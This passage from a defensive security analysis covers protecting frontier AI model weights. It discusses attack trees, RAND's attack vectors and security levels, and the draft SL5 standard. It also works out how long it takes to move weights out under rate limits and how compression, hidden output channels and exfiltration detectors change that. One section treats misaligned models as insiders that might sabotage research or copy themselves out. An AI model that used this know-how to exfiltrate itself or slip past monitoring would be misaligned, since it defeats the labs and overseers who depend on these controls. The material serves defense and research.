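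These percentages don't transfer to an AI lab. A lab presumably patches its machines better than the exercise's organizers did, and the exercise included no disgruntled employees. The exercise also tested a graph of software flaws, so a graph of permissions, which uses different data, needs its own test.

The causes of error are more likely to carry over. A permission graph might lack a fact, such as a cloud key left in an old script, just as Nexpose overlooked some flaws. It might also misinterpret the facts it has, as MulVAL did with its rule about administrator rights, by requiring one role to hold permissions for both the encrypted file and its key. Correcting one of these errors may not reveal the attack if the other remains.

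For this reason, a lab should rely more on a path the graph shows than on the absence of one. Engineers can check a path step by step. If the graph shows no path from a contractor's account to the weights, the lab should test that result before it relaxes any other control.

The lab could do so with a small version of the Swedish exercise. Before a red team begins, the lab would record which accounts can reach a dummy weight file according to the graph. Afterwards, it would fill in the same four cells and note, for every miss, whether the data, the rules or both were wrong.

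Even if the red team starts from 20 accounts that the graph marks as safe and never reaches the file, the lab can be 95% confident only that the graph is wrong about fewer than 14% of such accounts. This bound assumes that the 20 results are independent. They may not be if every account relies on the same login service, because one flaw in it could expose them all, just as the Windows flaw exposed 24 machines in Sweden.

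The red team may not know of such a flaw, but a state might. The lab can allow for this by giving the team control of the login service at the start and adding that control to the graph as a starting condition. The exercise then tests the graph's predictions about the remaining steps.

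## RAND's attack vectors and security levels for weights, 2023 to 2026

A lab can look for missing branches in its attack tree by comparing it with a list of known attacks. In 2023, RAND published an early version of such a list for weight theft, with about 40 ways an attacker might get a model's weights. OpenAI had described its own protection that October mainly by naming who held the weights. It said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND's final report, from 2024, lists 38 attack vectors, which are types of action that bring an attacker closer to the weights.

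### How RAND made and scored the list

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on national security for the government, and six worked in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news stories.

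RAND included most vectors because it found cases of attackers using them against real systems. Some attacks on AI systems are too new to have such cases, so RAND included them if most of the experts who commented thought them likely. It included a few advanced methods because several experts said that states had used them but that the evidence was not public. Readers can't verify those claims, but omitting the methods would bias the list towards those of attackers who get caught.

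The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes of attacker. RAND showed them provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls each score a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. It also overruled experts who called a vector infeasible for a class of attacker already known to have used it.

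The table shows one attack vector from each of the nine categories in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A score of 1 means that a single operation using that vector has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
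| Running unauthorized code (4) | Finding and using individual unreported flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Code flaws in that system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
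| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The experts largely agreed about the first four categories, which cover ordinary digital attacks, and mostly agreed that nobody could be sure about AI-specific attacks. Their answers about the last four categories varied widely, so a lab that uses the scores should trust them less for buildings, suppliers and people, which network data also tend to leave out.

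### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to assign protective measures to security levels. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level where that vector scores above 1 for the matching attacker class. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and an insider threat program first appears at SL3. The following table counts vectors by the attacker class at which they first score above 1.

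| Class | New vectors | Running total | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | 10 | 10 | Social engineering, exposed credentials, less secure copies |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 | Individual unreported flaws, compromised software suppliers |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 | Bribes, extortion, wiretaps |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 | Armed break-in, placing a candidate in a job at the lab |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 | Military takeover |

RAND's text says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its scores give nine, and the difference may be military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The other eight are:

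- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical effects such as a machine's power use
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing a candidate in a job at the lab
- putting pressure on the lab as an organization

RAND suggests that many companies may not have these in mind, because a defense against criminals doesn't require them.

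The scores don't fully determine the levels. Based on the scores alone, SL5 would add only defenses against a military takeover, but it also adds a completely isolated network and twice as many independent layers as SL4. Attacks on less secure copies of the weights already score 2 for amateurs, but the rule that weights stay on servers begins only at SL2. RAND adjusted the levels through repeated consultations with experts to account for redundancy and interactions between measures.

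A score of 1 doesn't make an attack negligible either. If a vector works 10% of the time and ten operations try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. RAND warns about such repeated attempts, but its threshold applies to one operation at a time.

#### Compared with a minimal cut

RAND's rule is to defend against every vector the attacker can use. Whether a vector belongs in a minimal cut also depends on what else the lab blocks. OC3 attackers can use vectors that match leaves a, b, c and d of the reference tree, so the rule calls for measures against all four, at a total cost of 6 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 15 using the earlier invented figures. The cheapest cut, {b, c, d}, costs 9 and leaves staff accounts (a) unprotected.

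With the extra 6, both account routes now contain two blocked steps. An analyst can also apply the rule without knowing how the steps combine, and it covers attacks that the analyst forgot to draw. For example, the cheapest cut did not stop the supplier who can read the weights (f), but vendors with access score 2 for OC3, so RAND's rule would call for a measure against them.

RAND gives little help in deciding where to start to a lab that can afford only half of a level. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to build. A lab with a budget of 9 could use a cut calculation to determine that it should leave *a* until later.

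### The list as a tree

RAND's list has no AND nodes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a vector is a single technique and that a real attack usually chains several from different categories. The categories also overlap, because attackers run unauthorized code to steal credentials or tamper with suppliers' products. Some categories therefore belong under more than one leaf.

| RAND's category | Place in the reference tree |
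| --- | --- |
| Running unauthorized code | a and b |
| Compromising existing credentials | a, with the expansion of illegitimate access under b |
| Undermining the access control system | b |
| Bypassing the primary security system | d for less secure copies; b for wrong settings and weaker login schemes |
| AI-specific attacks | b for flaws in machine-learning software; a new branch for extraction and distillation |
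| Nontrivial access to data or networks | a for intercepted passwords; new leaves for side channels and isolated networks |
| Unauthorized physical access | New leaves for reaching the machines in person and for carrying storage media out (h) |
| Supply chain attacks | A new leaf for suppliers who can read the weights (f); a and b for tampered products |
| Human intelligence | c |

RAND's list has almost no vectors for leaf e, moving the data out. None of the 38 names describes sending terabytes over an ordinary network connection, although all three attacks in the reference tree need that step. RAND's definition of a vector does include getting the weights out, and SL4 limits the rate of outgoing data. But a team that filled in its tree from the list alone would have few ways to get the weights out, even though it would have many ways to gain access.

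Model extraction and distillation avoid the rest of the tree. In extraction, the attacker reconstructs weights from the model's answers, and in distillation they train another model to imitate those answers. They don't need to read the weight file or move it out. If we call this leaf x, the formula becomes

x ∨ (e ∧ ((a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ d) ∨ c))

Now {x} is a complete attack, so every cut must include x, and blocking e alone is no longer enough. Starting at SL3, RAND's measures against x include a cap on queries from the same credentials. Both vectors score only 3 even for OC5, but RAND lists them among the vectors that could change very rapidly. A distilled model is an imitation, so it belongs in the tree only if the lab counts a close substitute as a usable copy.

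### Why the scores don't work as leaf probabilities

RAND defines its scores as chances of success, so an analyst might put them on the leaves of an attack tree and multiply them. For OC2, social engineering scores 4 and expanding illegitimate access scores 3. The midpoints of those bands give a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of taking over an account and extending its permissions, and the full bands give a range of 0.24 to 0.48.

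Even the wider range is misleading, because each score already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks the vector depends on. The 0.5 for expanding access therefore includes the chance of getting an account, so multiplying it by 0.7 counts that step twice. If social engineering were the only way in, the chance of extending a stolen account's permissions would be 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. The tree needs conditional probabilities like this one, which RAND's scores don't provide.

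The scores also include the attacker's willingness to attempt the attack, given the cost and risk. OC4's score of 2 for an armed break-in could mean that most attempts would fail, or that most intelligence services would rather not try. The difference matters to a lab that has blocked every quieter route, since an attacker with no other option may become more willing to try a break-in.

RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so many of the scores will be too high for a lab with better protection. Where a vector attacks a particular defense, such as protected hardware, RAND also assumes the victim has that defense. Scores in the same column can therefore apply to victims with different defenses.

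Scores within a class can also describe different attackers, because each score applies to whichever member of the class is best at that attack. For OC3, an analyst could therefore multiply a criminal syndicate's chance of success at one step by a disgruntled employee's chance at the next.

Combining the scores as alternatives doesn't work either. Ten vectors score above 1 for amateurs (OC1), three with a 3 and seven with a 2. If an amateur tried all ten independently, each with a chance of success in the middle of its band, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Yet the scores assume a victim at SL1, which RAND defines as likely to thwart amateurs. These are consistent because "success" here means only getting closer to the weights.

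Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, multiplies probabilities in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He imagines a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of 50 employees with full access to the weights won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 20 employees, it rises to 67%.

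But Nevo's 2% is a thought experiment about how well people can know their colleagues when the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It is 2,000 times Bryant's cautious estimate of the yearly rate of insiders in a large workforce, so the calculation works better as an argument for limiting access than as a forecast.

RAND's scores are still useful for pruning a tree because they indicate which leaves a given class of attacker could plausibly attempt. The lab can then estimate the chance of each step under its own defenses.

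### What the scores leave out

RAND expects its assessments to err on the low side, because the most capable attackers use methods that are unknown or have never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Several intrusions from 2019 onwards support this.

Scoring each vector separately also leaves out the attacker's skill in combining them. A team that scores 3 on two vectors may combine them in a way that nobody at the lab has thought of. An attack tree can represent that combination only after somebody has thought of it.

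Adding up leaf costs also overstates what a state pays if it already has a stock of unreported software flaws. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Nevo describes two ways to build such a stock. Nevo says that Chinese rules require researchers and organizations with any presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software makers.

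RAND also assumes that the state attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A lab in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations would find it much harder to protect its weights than the scores imply.

### Lists and levels, or trees?

The main argument for levels is that people outside the lab can use them. Developers keep much of their threat modeling private, and RAND agrees that they should. But RAND argues that without shared reference points, two organizations can reach very different ideas of what good security requires. A government can ask whether a lab meets SL3 without seeing a map of its systems. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) used the levels this way when it said that no company then met SL3. Publishing an attack tree for a real lab would give these readers more detail than they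 need and would also give that detail to thieves.

Security levels also make it harder to claim more precision than the evidence allows. A reader can see that "likely thwart" is a judgment, whereas a root probability of 0.174 looks like a measurement even when every leaf probability is a guess.

However, a security level doesn't show how one weakness leads to the next. A lab could have every SL3 measure in place and still give two harmless-looking roles permissions that together expose the weights. RAND acknowledges that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's own needs, and says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

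The security levels most relevant to state attackers are the least settled. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are still more useful than an attack tree or graph to a regulator comparing labs. An engineer deciding which permission to remove needs the tree or graph, and can check it for missing branches against RAND's list of attack vectors.

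RAND noted in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand. The policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and RAND offered its own levels as a rough blueprint.

### The SL5 Standard

When RAND defined SL5 in 2024, many of its measures still needed development. The SL5 Task Force starts from that problem in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

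*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the task force's first draft. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, by adding stricter settings and guidance to selected entries. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and hardware, so that labs can still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

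Besides weights, the draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, as well as the models' inputs and outputs. Its goals are to prevent theft, tampering and disruption. Each of these goals would need its own attack tree.

Weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code can run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, a version of the cut {e}, should prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". Larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. This gives thieves another chance to steal a disk, but they would also need the key.

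The draft addresses some shared failures directly. Connections between buildings need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product shouldn't defeat both. The draft also describes "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that the system authorizes individually. In an attack tree, this is an AND node made of permitted steps. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such attacks.

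#### Misaligned models as insiders

The draft's threat model includes compromised AI models and misaligned ones, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Either kind might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab. The draft classifies this as a distinct form of insider threat. According to the draft, the defenses needed against it overlap substantially with those against states. The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, though later versions probably will.

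Leaf e shows the overlap, because a bandwidth limit works the same way whether a person or a model starts the transfer. The draft also has models run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, so an analyst could start a permission graph from one of these environments and search for routes to the weights.

Controls on people carry over less well to AI agents. Background interviews and guarded doors do not constrain a model. Requiring two approvals helps only if the approvers can fail independently, and two agents running the same model might make the same decision for the same reason. The draft requires at least one of its most thoroughly vetted staff to help approve any operation on the weights, so two such agents could not approve one by themselves.

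### From weights to algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to the theft of algorithmic insights, such as new training techniques. They kept the nine categories and listed 44 vectors, including six specific to insights, such as questioning employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff. Their list also differs from RAND's 38 vectors for weights in other ways. For example, it omits password cracking and model distillation and adds the removal of devices and storage, so a lab that protects both weights and insights should use both lists.

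The scores aren't comparable either. For the new report, 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025 answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If every expert thought an attack had a 60% chance of success, they might all answer yes, which would give it the top score, although 60% falls between a 3 and a 4 on RAND's earlier scale.

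This makes some differences between the reports hard to interpret. In the 2024 report, attacks through code that a lab builds into its own software scored 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. In the 2026 report, software supply chain attacks scored highly for every class. The attacks may have become easier, the experts may have differed, the yes-or-no method may have raised the scores, or insights may be easier to steal than weights.

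## Estimates for moving the weights out unnoticed, 2024 to 2026

All three attacks in the reference tree need leaf e, moving the data out, so blocking it alone stops all three, except when a thief carries a disk out of the building. The thief's chance of moving the data out unnoticed depends on the size of the copy, how fast data can leave and how well the lab monitors its traffic.

### Limits on outgoing data

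Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that the total output of a lab's best model is probably similar in size to its weights, because a lab that expected to spend far more on running a model than on training it would usually do better to train a stronger one. If so, capping outgoing data just above what customers need would leave little capacity for stealing the weights, even for a thief who fully controlled the servers. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that such a cap could cheaply force attackers to get past the data center's physical security. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because labs had started to release smaller models.

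The lab can lower the cap by compressing its outputs. Greenblatt suggests placing a weaker model outside the protected servers to predict the text, so that the servers send only what that model gets wrong. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) supports this idea, since text generally compresses better than weights. It also points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever the method.

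When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outbound traffic. Anthropic's systems can block transfers that use unusual amounts of bandwidth. The company did not publish the limit. It expected limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low.

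RAND does give figures, as examples. The last column applies them to a two-terabyte model.

| Level | What the limit covers | Example limit | Time to move 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | One researcher's output from a server that runs their own code on the weights | 1 GB a month | 167 years |
| SL4 | All continuous connections out of the protected area, enforced in hardware | 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years |
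| SL5 | Everything that leaves a completely isolated network, on any medium | 50 GB a month | 3.3 years |

RAND would allow about 50 accounts to have an SL3 quota, and together they could move 50 GB a month, so the quota is less strict than it looks. The SL5 limit is stricter than a comparison with the SL4 figure suggests, because it also covers disks and documents, several people must approve each removal, and the SL4 limit on connections still applies.

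A strict limit also restricts the lab's own work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the draft SL5 standard's rule on moving larger files by encrypted physical media may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### The calculation

The transfer time T, in days, is the size of the copy divided by the permitted daily rate. If the lab has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the probability that the thief goes unnoticed for the whole transfer is (1 − p)ᵀ.

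Suppose a thief can move out at most 20 GB a day and the lab has a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day. Moving 2 TB takes 100 days, and the probability of going unnoticed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Moving a copy one tenth the size takes 10 days, and the probability rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

To offset the smaller copy, the lab would have to cut the limit to 2 GB a day or raise its daily chance of detection from 2% to 18%. The smaller copy also raises the chance of theft at the root of the reference tree from 0.05 to 0.28. This result uses the new figures for e and the earlier invented probabilities, which give the attacker a 0.348 chance of reaching a readable copy.

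### How small a useful copy can be

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model must still run fast. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies a thief who doesn't need that speed. The thief can compress the weights until the model is badly damaged, move them out, and then repair the model with further training, which costs far less than training a new one.

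In this threat model, the attacker already controls a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't enter the building. The lab inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as its customers need. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights in ordinary answers to accounts they control. The theft fails if the lab notices it before the transfer ends.

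Brown and colleagues tested two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25. The size reductions assume 16 bits per weight in the original models.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
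| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed by a factor of about 14, which the paper rounds up to 16. But the exam score may not reflect all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed copy gave the correct next word or word fragment a probability about a third lower, on average, than the original did.

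The larger model lost 22 points under milder compression. It also received only 50 million tokens of repair training instead of a billion, so the two results are hard to compare. At 3 bits per weight, an existing compression method did just as well on this model, so a fivefold reduction did not require the new technique.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might shrink by a factor of 160. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. They did not run full evaluations of the Llama models, so their work does not show how well a frontier model would perform after this compression.

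#### From months to days

For their time estimates, Brown and colleagues assume a model the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the output for hidden data. Using these upper limits, their formula gives the following results for a full copy and for one 32 times smaller:

| What users receive | Time, full copy | Time, compressed | Chance unseen, full | Chance unseen, compressed |
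| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 16 years | 188 days | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days | 0.89 | 0.996 |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 0.994 | Over 0.999 |

The paper's finding that transfer time falls from months to days matches the row for text and images. For a text service, compression makes an otherwise infeasible attack possible in six months. Adding images speeds up the theft by a factor of 51, more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that send images and voice to users, so that the servers holding the weights need to send out only text.

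The 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per weight, lower than any level in the table of exam scores. With the 14-fold reduction, which lowered the smaller model's score by 1.6 points, the text-and-images theft would take about 8 days.

### Three defenses

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to change the weights themselves.

The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it made compression 3 to 10% harder. If that means the stolen copy would be 10% larger, the 10-day theft in the earlier example would take 11 days, and the chance of going undetected would fall from 0.82 to 0.80.

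The second defense was a "moving target", in which the lab regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. The researchers found that a thief could undo this by converting every piece to a standard form. They recovered a single layer easily, although relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defense is not enough by itself.

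The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where the lab deployed that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without error after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, and the reported test did not include the heavy compression they expect a thief to use.

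Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising of the three because it is cheap and effective. But it doesn't lower the chance that leaf e succeeds. It helps the lab only if investigators find the stolen copy and can read its weights, which a state can prevent by keeping the model on its own servers. The watermark might still deter a company that wants to sell the model, or help the lab find which site leaked.

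### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the rate limit holds. If the limit is only a software setting on machines the thief controls, the thief may be able to remove it. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could then carry two terabytes in 27 minutes, so a 2% daily chance of detection would hardly matter. RAND's hardware limit is meant to keep working even if those machines are compromised.

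Checking a model's answers can reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use to move the weights out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares each answer with what the model should have produced. From tests on a 30-billion-weight model, the researchers estimated that a thief who avoids detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one. At the same rate, stealing a copy 32 times smaller would take about six days.

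#### More than one exit

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, finishing before anyone can intervene. If the 20 GB limit applied to each server separately, an attacker using ten servers could cut the 100-day theft to 10 days. The limit should therefore apply to the total across all servers.

A second data center has its own exit and needs its own limit. Suppose both sites allow 20 GB a day, and each has an independent 2% chance per day of noticing the theft. The thief needs only 50 days but has to escape two checks a day, so the chance of staying unseen is still 0.13. The second exit helps the thief if the lab monitors it less closely or sets a higher limit on it.

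#### A detection chance that changes

Brown and colleagues note that their model does not account for the possibility that a more active attacker is easier to detect. If halving the transfer rate also halves the daily chance of detection, to 1%, the theft takes 200 days and the chance of staying unseen remains 0.13. Going slower then doesn't help the thief, though a smaller copy still does.

The lab may also be wrong about whether its monitoring works. Suppose the monitoring is equally likely to have a 4% chance of detecting the theft each day or no chance at all. The average daily chance is still 2%, but the thief's chance of staying unseen for 100 days is 0.51, compared with 0.13 if the daily chance were certain to be 2%. Extra days help the lab only if the monitoring has a real chance of detecting the theft each day.

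Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a detector that adds up small deviations over many answers. They tested it on four models, using simulated streams of 250 answers. When the attacker did not know the random numbers used to choose each word, the detector caught every attack stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms on harmless streams.

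An attacker who knew those numbers could hide better. The detector caught every stream hidden this way from one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none from another at 0.030. A constant daily chance of detection fits neither case well, because detection was almost certain after enough answers from the first model and did not happen within 250 answers from the second. Even at 0.030 bits per token, moving two terabytes would still take more than 500 trillion tokens of output.

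Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine evidence over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the earlier detector to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, it flagged nearly every harmless stream and missed every stream from the attacker who lacked the random numbers. A lab therefore can't assume that a detector's slowdown estimate also gives it a usable alarm.

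#### Part of a model, or only a key

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. RAND is more cautious, because many models consist of partly separate "experts", and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. In the 2% example, moving a quarter of the full-size weights would take 25 days and have a 0.60 chance of going unnoticed.

A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup needs only the decryption key, which is small enough to steal within any practical rate limit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly warn that leak rates too slow for stealing weights can still be enough for small secrets. The lab therefore has to protect the key by other means, such as a key service that never releases it.

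### How one paper can change the estimate

Suppose a lab calculated the 0.13 in 2025 and entered it at leaf e. If it accepted in January 2026 that a copy one tenth the size would be good enough, the correct value would be 0.82, even with the same servers, staff and rate limit. The lab should therefore record the assumed copy size, rate and detection chance beside the result, so it can recalculate when one changes. Costs and skill levels elsewhere in the tree can become outdated too.

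For the most capable attackers, 0.13 may always have been wrong, because a state could have developed the technique before anyone published it. In 2024, RAND advised labs to assume that the effective size of the weights was at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less. A lab that followed this advice would already have used 0.82. With a 32-fold reduction, the value would be 0.94.

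A strict limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of even a much smaller copy of the weights. If RAND's example limit of 5% of the weights' size a year were set for a two-terabyte model, a copy 1/32 that size would take 228 days to move out. If the lab has a 2% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief has a 1% chance of going unnoticed for that long. At the 0.1% daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, the thief's chance rises to 80%, so the lab needs good monitoring as well as a low limit. RAND also warns that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, because the whole file might then fit within the traffic that customers need.

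## The paths that real intrusions took, 2019 to 2026

Estimates for leaf e, or any other leaf, are useful only if intruders take the routes in the tree. The Swedish exercise tested one attack graph on a network that researchers had set up for the purpose. Real intrusions are a better test of what an attack model leaves out, because the attackers choose their own targets, tools and timing. They are also harder to interpret, because victims rarely publish the attack model they were using, if they had one.

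### Three ways to miss a path

When an intruder gets through, at least one step on the path usually falls into one of three groups:

- An unlisted step is of a type that no public catalogue or research described before the intrusion.
- A missing connection is of a known type, but the victim's own model did not include it.
- A tolerated connection was known to the victim, who thought attackers were unlikely to use it or left it in place for some other reason.

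Leaf d, the less protected second copy, could fall into any of three categories. The step would be unlisted if nobody had thought of stealing weights from anywhere but the main store. The connection would be missing if the lab knew that second copies were a risk but had no record of a snapshot on one researcher's server. The connection would be tolerated if the snapshot was in the lab's inventory and the researcher had permission to keep it until the project ended.

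Identifying unlisted steps takes research. A longer catalogue would not help with missing connections, which need better data about the lab's own systems, or with tolerated connections, which need somebody with the authority to remove them.

An outsider can check whether a step was unlisted by looking at what researchers had already published. Telling a missing connection from a tolerated one requires evidence of what the victim knew beforehand, such as an audit finding, an alert or a decision to delay a repair, because the route was open in both cases.

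### Five intrusions from 2019 to 2024

The theft of a Microsoft signing key has the most useful public record. In May 2023, a group linked to China used the key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. It read the e-mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government had set up to study major incidents, reviewed the case in 2024. Its review and Microsoft's own account cover three steps:

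- Microsoft does not know how the group got the key, so nobody can classify that step.
- The key dated from 2016 and should have stopped working years earlier. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had led to a major outage. It had no automatic replacement ready. The old key was a tolerated connection.
- The key was meant for consumer accounts, but the e-mail system for organizations accepted it too. Microsoft said that the system's developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library made the necessary check. This was a missing connection.

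One intrusion can therefore contain more than one kind of miss, and the test works better on steps than on whole cases.

The evidence on Capital One is almost as good. In March 2019, a former employee of Amazon's cloud business got through a badly configured firewall at the bank and obtained the credentials of the role attached to it. That role could read the bank's storage and have the files decrypted, and she copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank's regulator fined it $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The regulator found that internal auditors had missed many weaknesses, which correspond to missing connections in an attack graph, and that the board had not made managers fix some of the weaknesses the auditors did raise, which correspond to tolerated connections. The public order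 doesn't specify whether the auditors had missed or raised the weakness in this role.

SolarWinds makes software that organizations use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers put malicious code into its updates in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then exploited that access at about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. At some victims, they also forged login tokens. Both methods were already known. In December 2020, the month the intrusion became public, the US Government Accountability Office reported on how 23 agencies managed the risk from technology suppliers. None had fully adopted the basic practices it looked for, and 14 had adopted none of them. This suggests that the agencies tolerated a risk they knew about in general, though it doesn't show that any of them had considered this supplier.

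In November 2023, a group that Microsoft attributes to Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old test account at the company that did not require a second proof of identity. The group then reached an old test application that had extensive rights over Microsoft's corporate systems, and used those rights to read the e-mail of senior executives and security staff. Identity graphs are designed to show links like this one between a test system and the main one. Microsoft has not published whether anyone there had recorded the link, so staff could have missed it, or known about it and tolerated it.

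In the xz case, which had no single victim, somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a free compression tool, and became one of its maintainers. A release of xz in February 2024 contained a hidden backdoor aimed at the program that many Linux computers use for remote logins. That program does not normally use xz, but some Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the xz library, so an analyst looking at the login program's own source code would not have seen the connection.

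| Intrusion | Connection that mattered | Kind of miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital One, 2019 | Firewall's role to customer data | Missing or tolerated |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Supplier's update to customers' networks | Missing or tolerated; the agencies' record suggests tolerated |
| Signing key, 2023 | Old key still valid | Tolerated |
| | Consumer key accepted for organizations | Missing |
| Microsoft e-mail, 2023–24 | Test application to corporate e-mail | Missing or tolerated |
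| xz, 2024 | Compression tool to remote logins | Missing or tolerated |

Every step that investigators have explained was of a type already listed. This finding depends on how broadly one defines a type, because almost anything is a known type if "supply chain attack" counts as one. But it holds for xz even under a narrower definition, because in 2018 a stranger had already taken over a popular JavaScript package from its tired maintainer, and malicious code followed. The attacker's patience and the indirect route to the login program were new in the xz case.

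Finding out what was connected to what, and acting on it, would have helped more against these intrusions than comparing an attack tree with a longer list of attack types.

### Weights that got out

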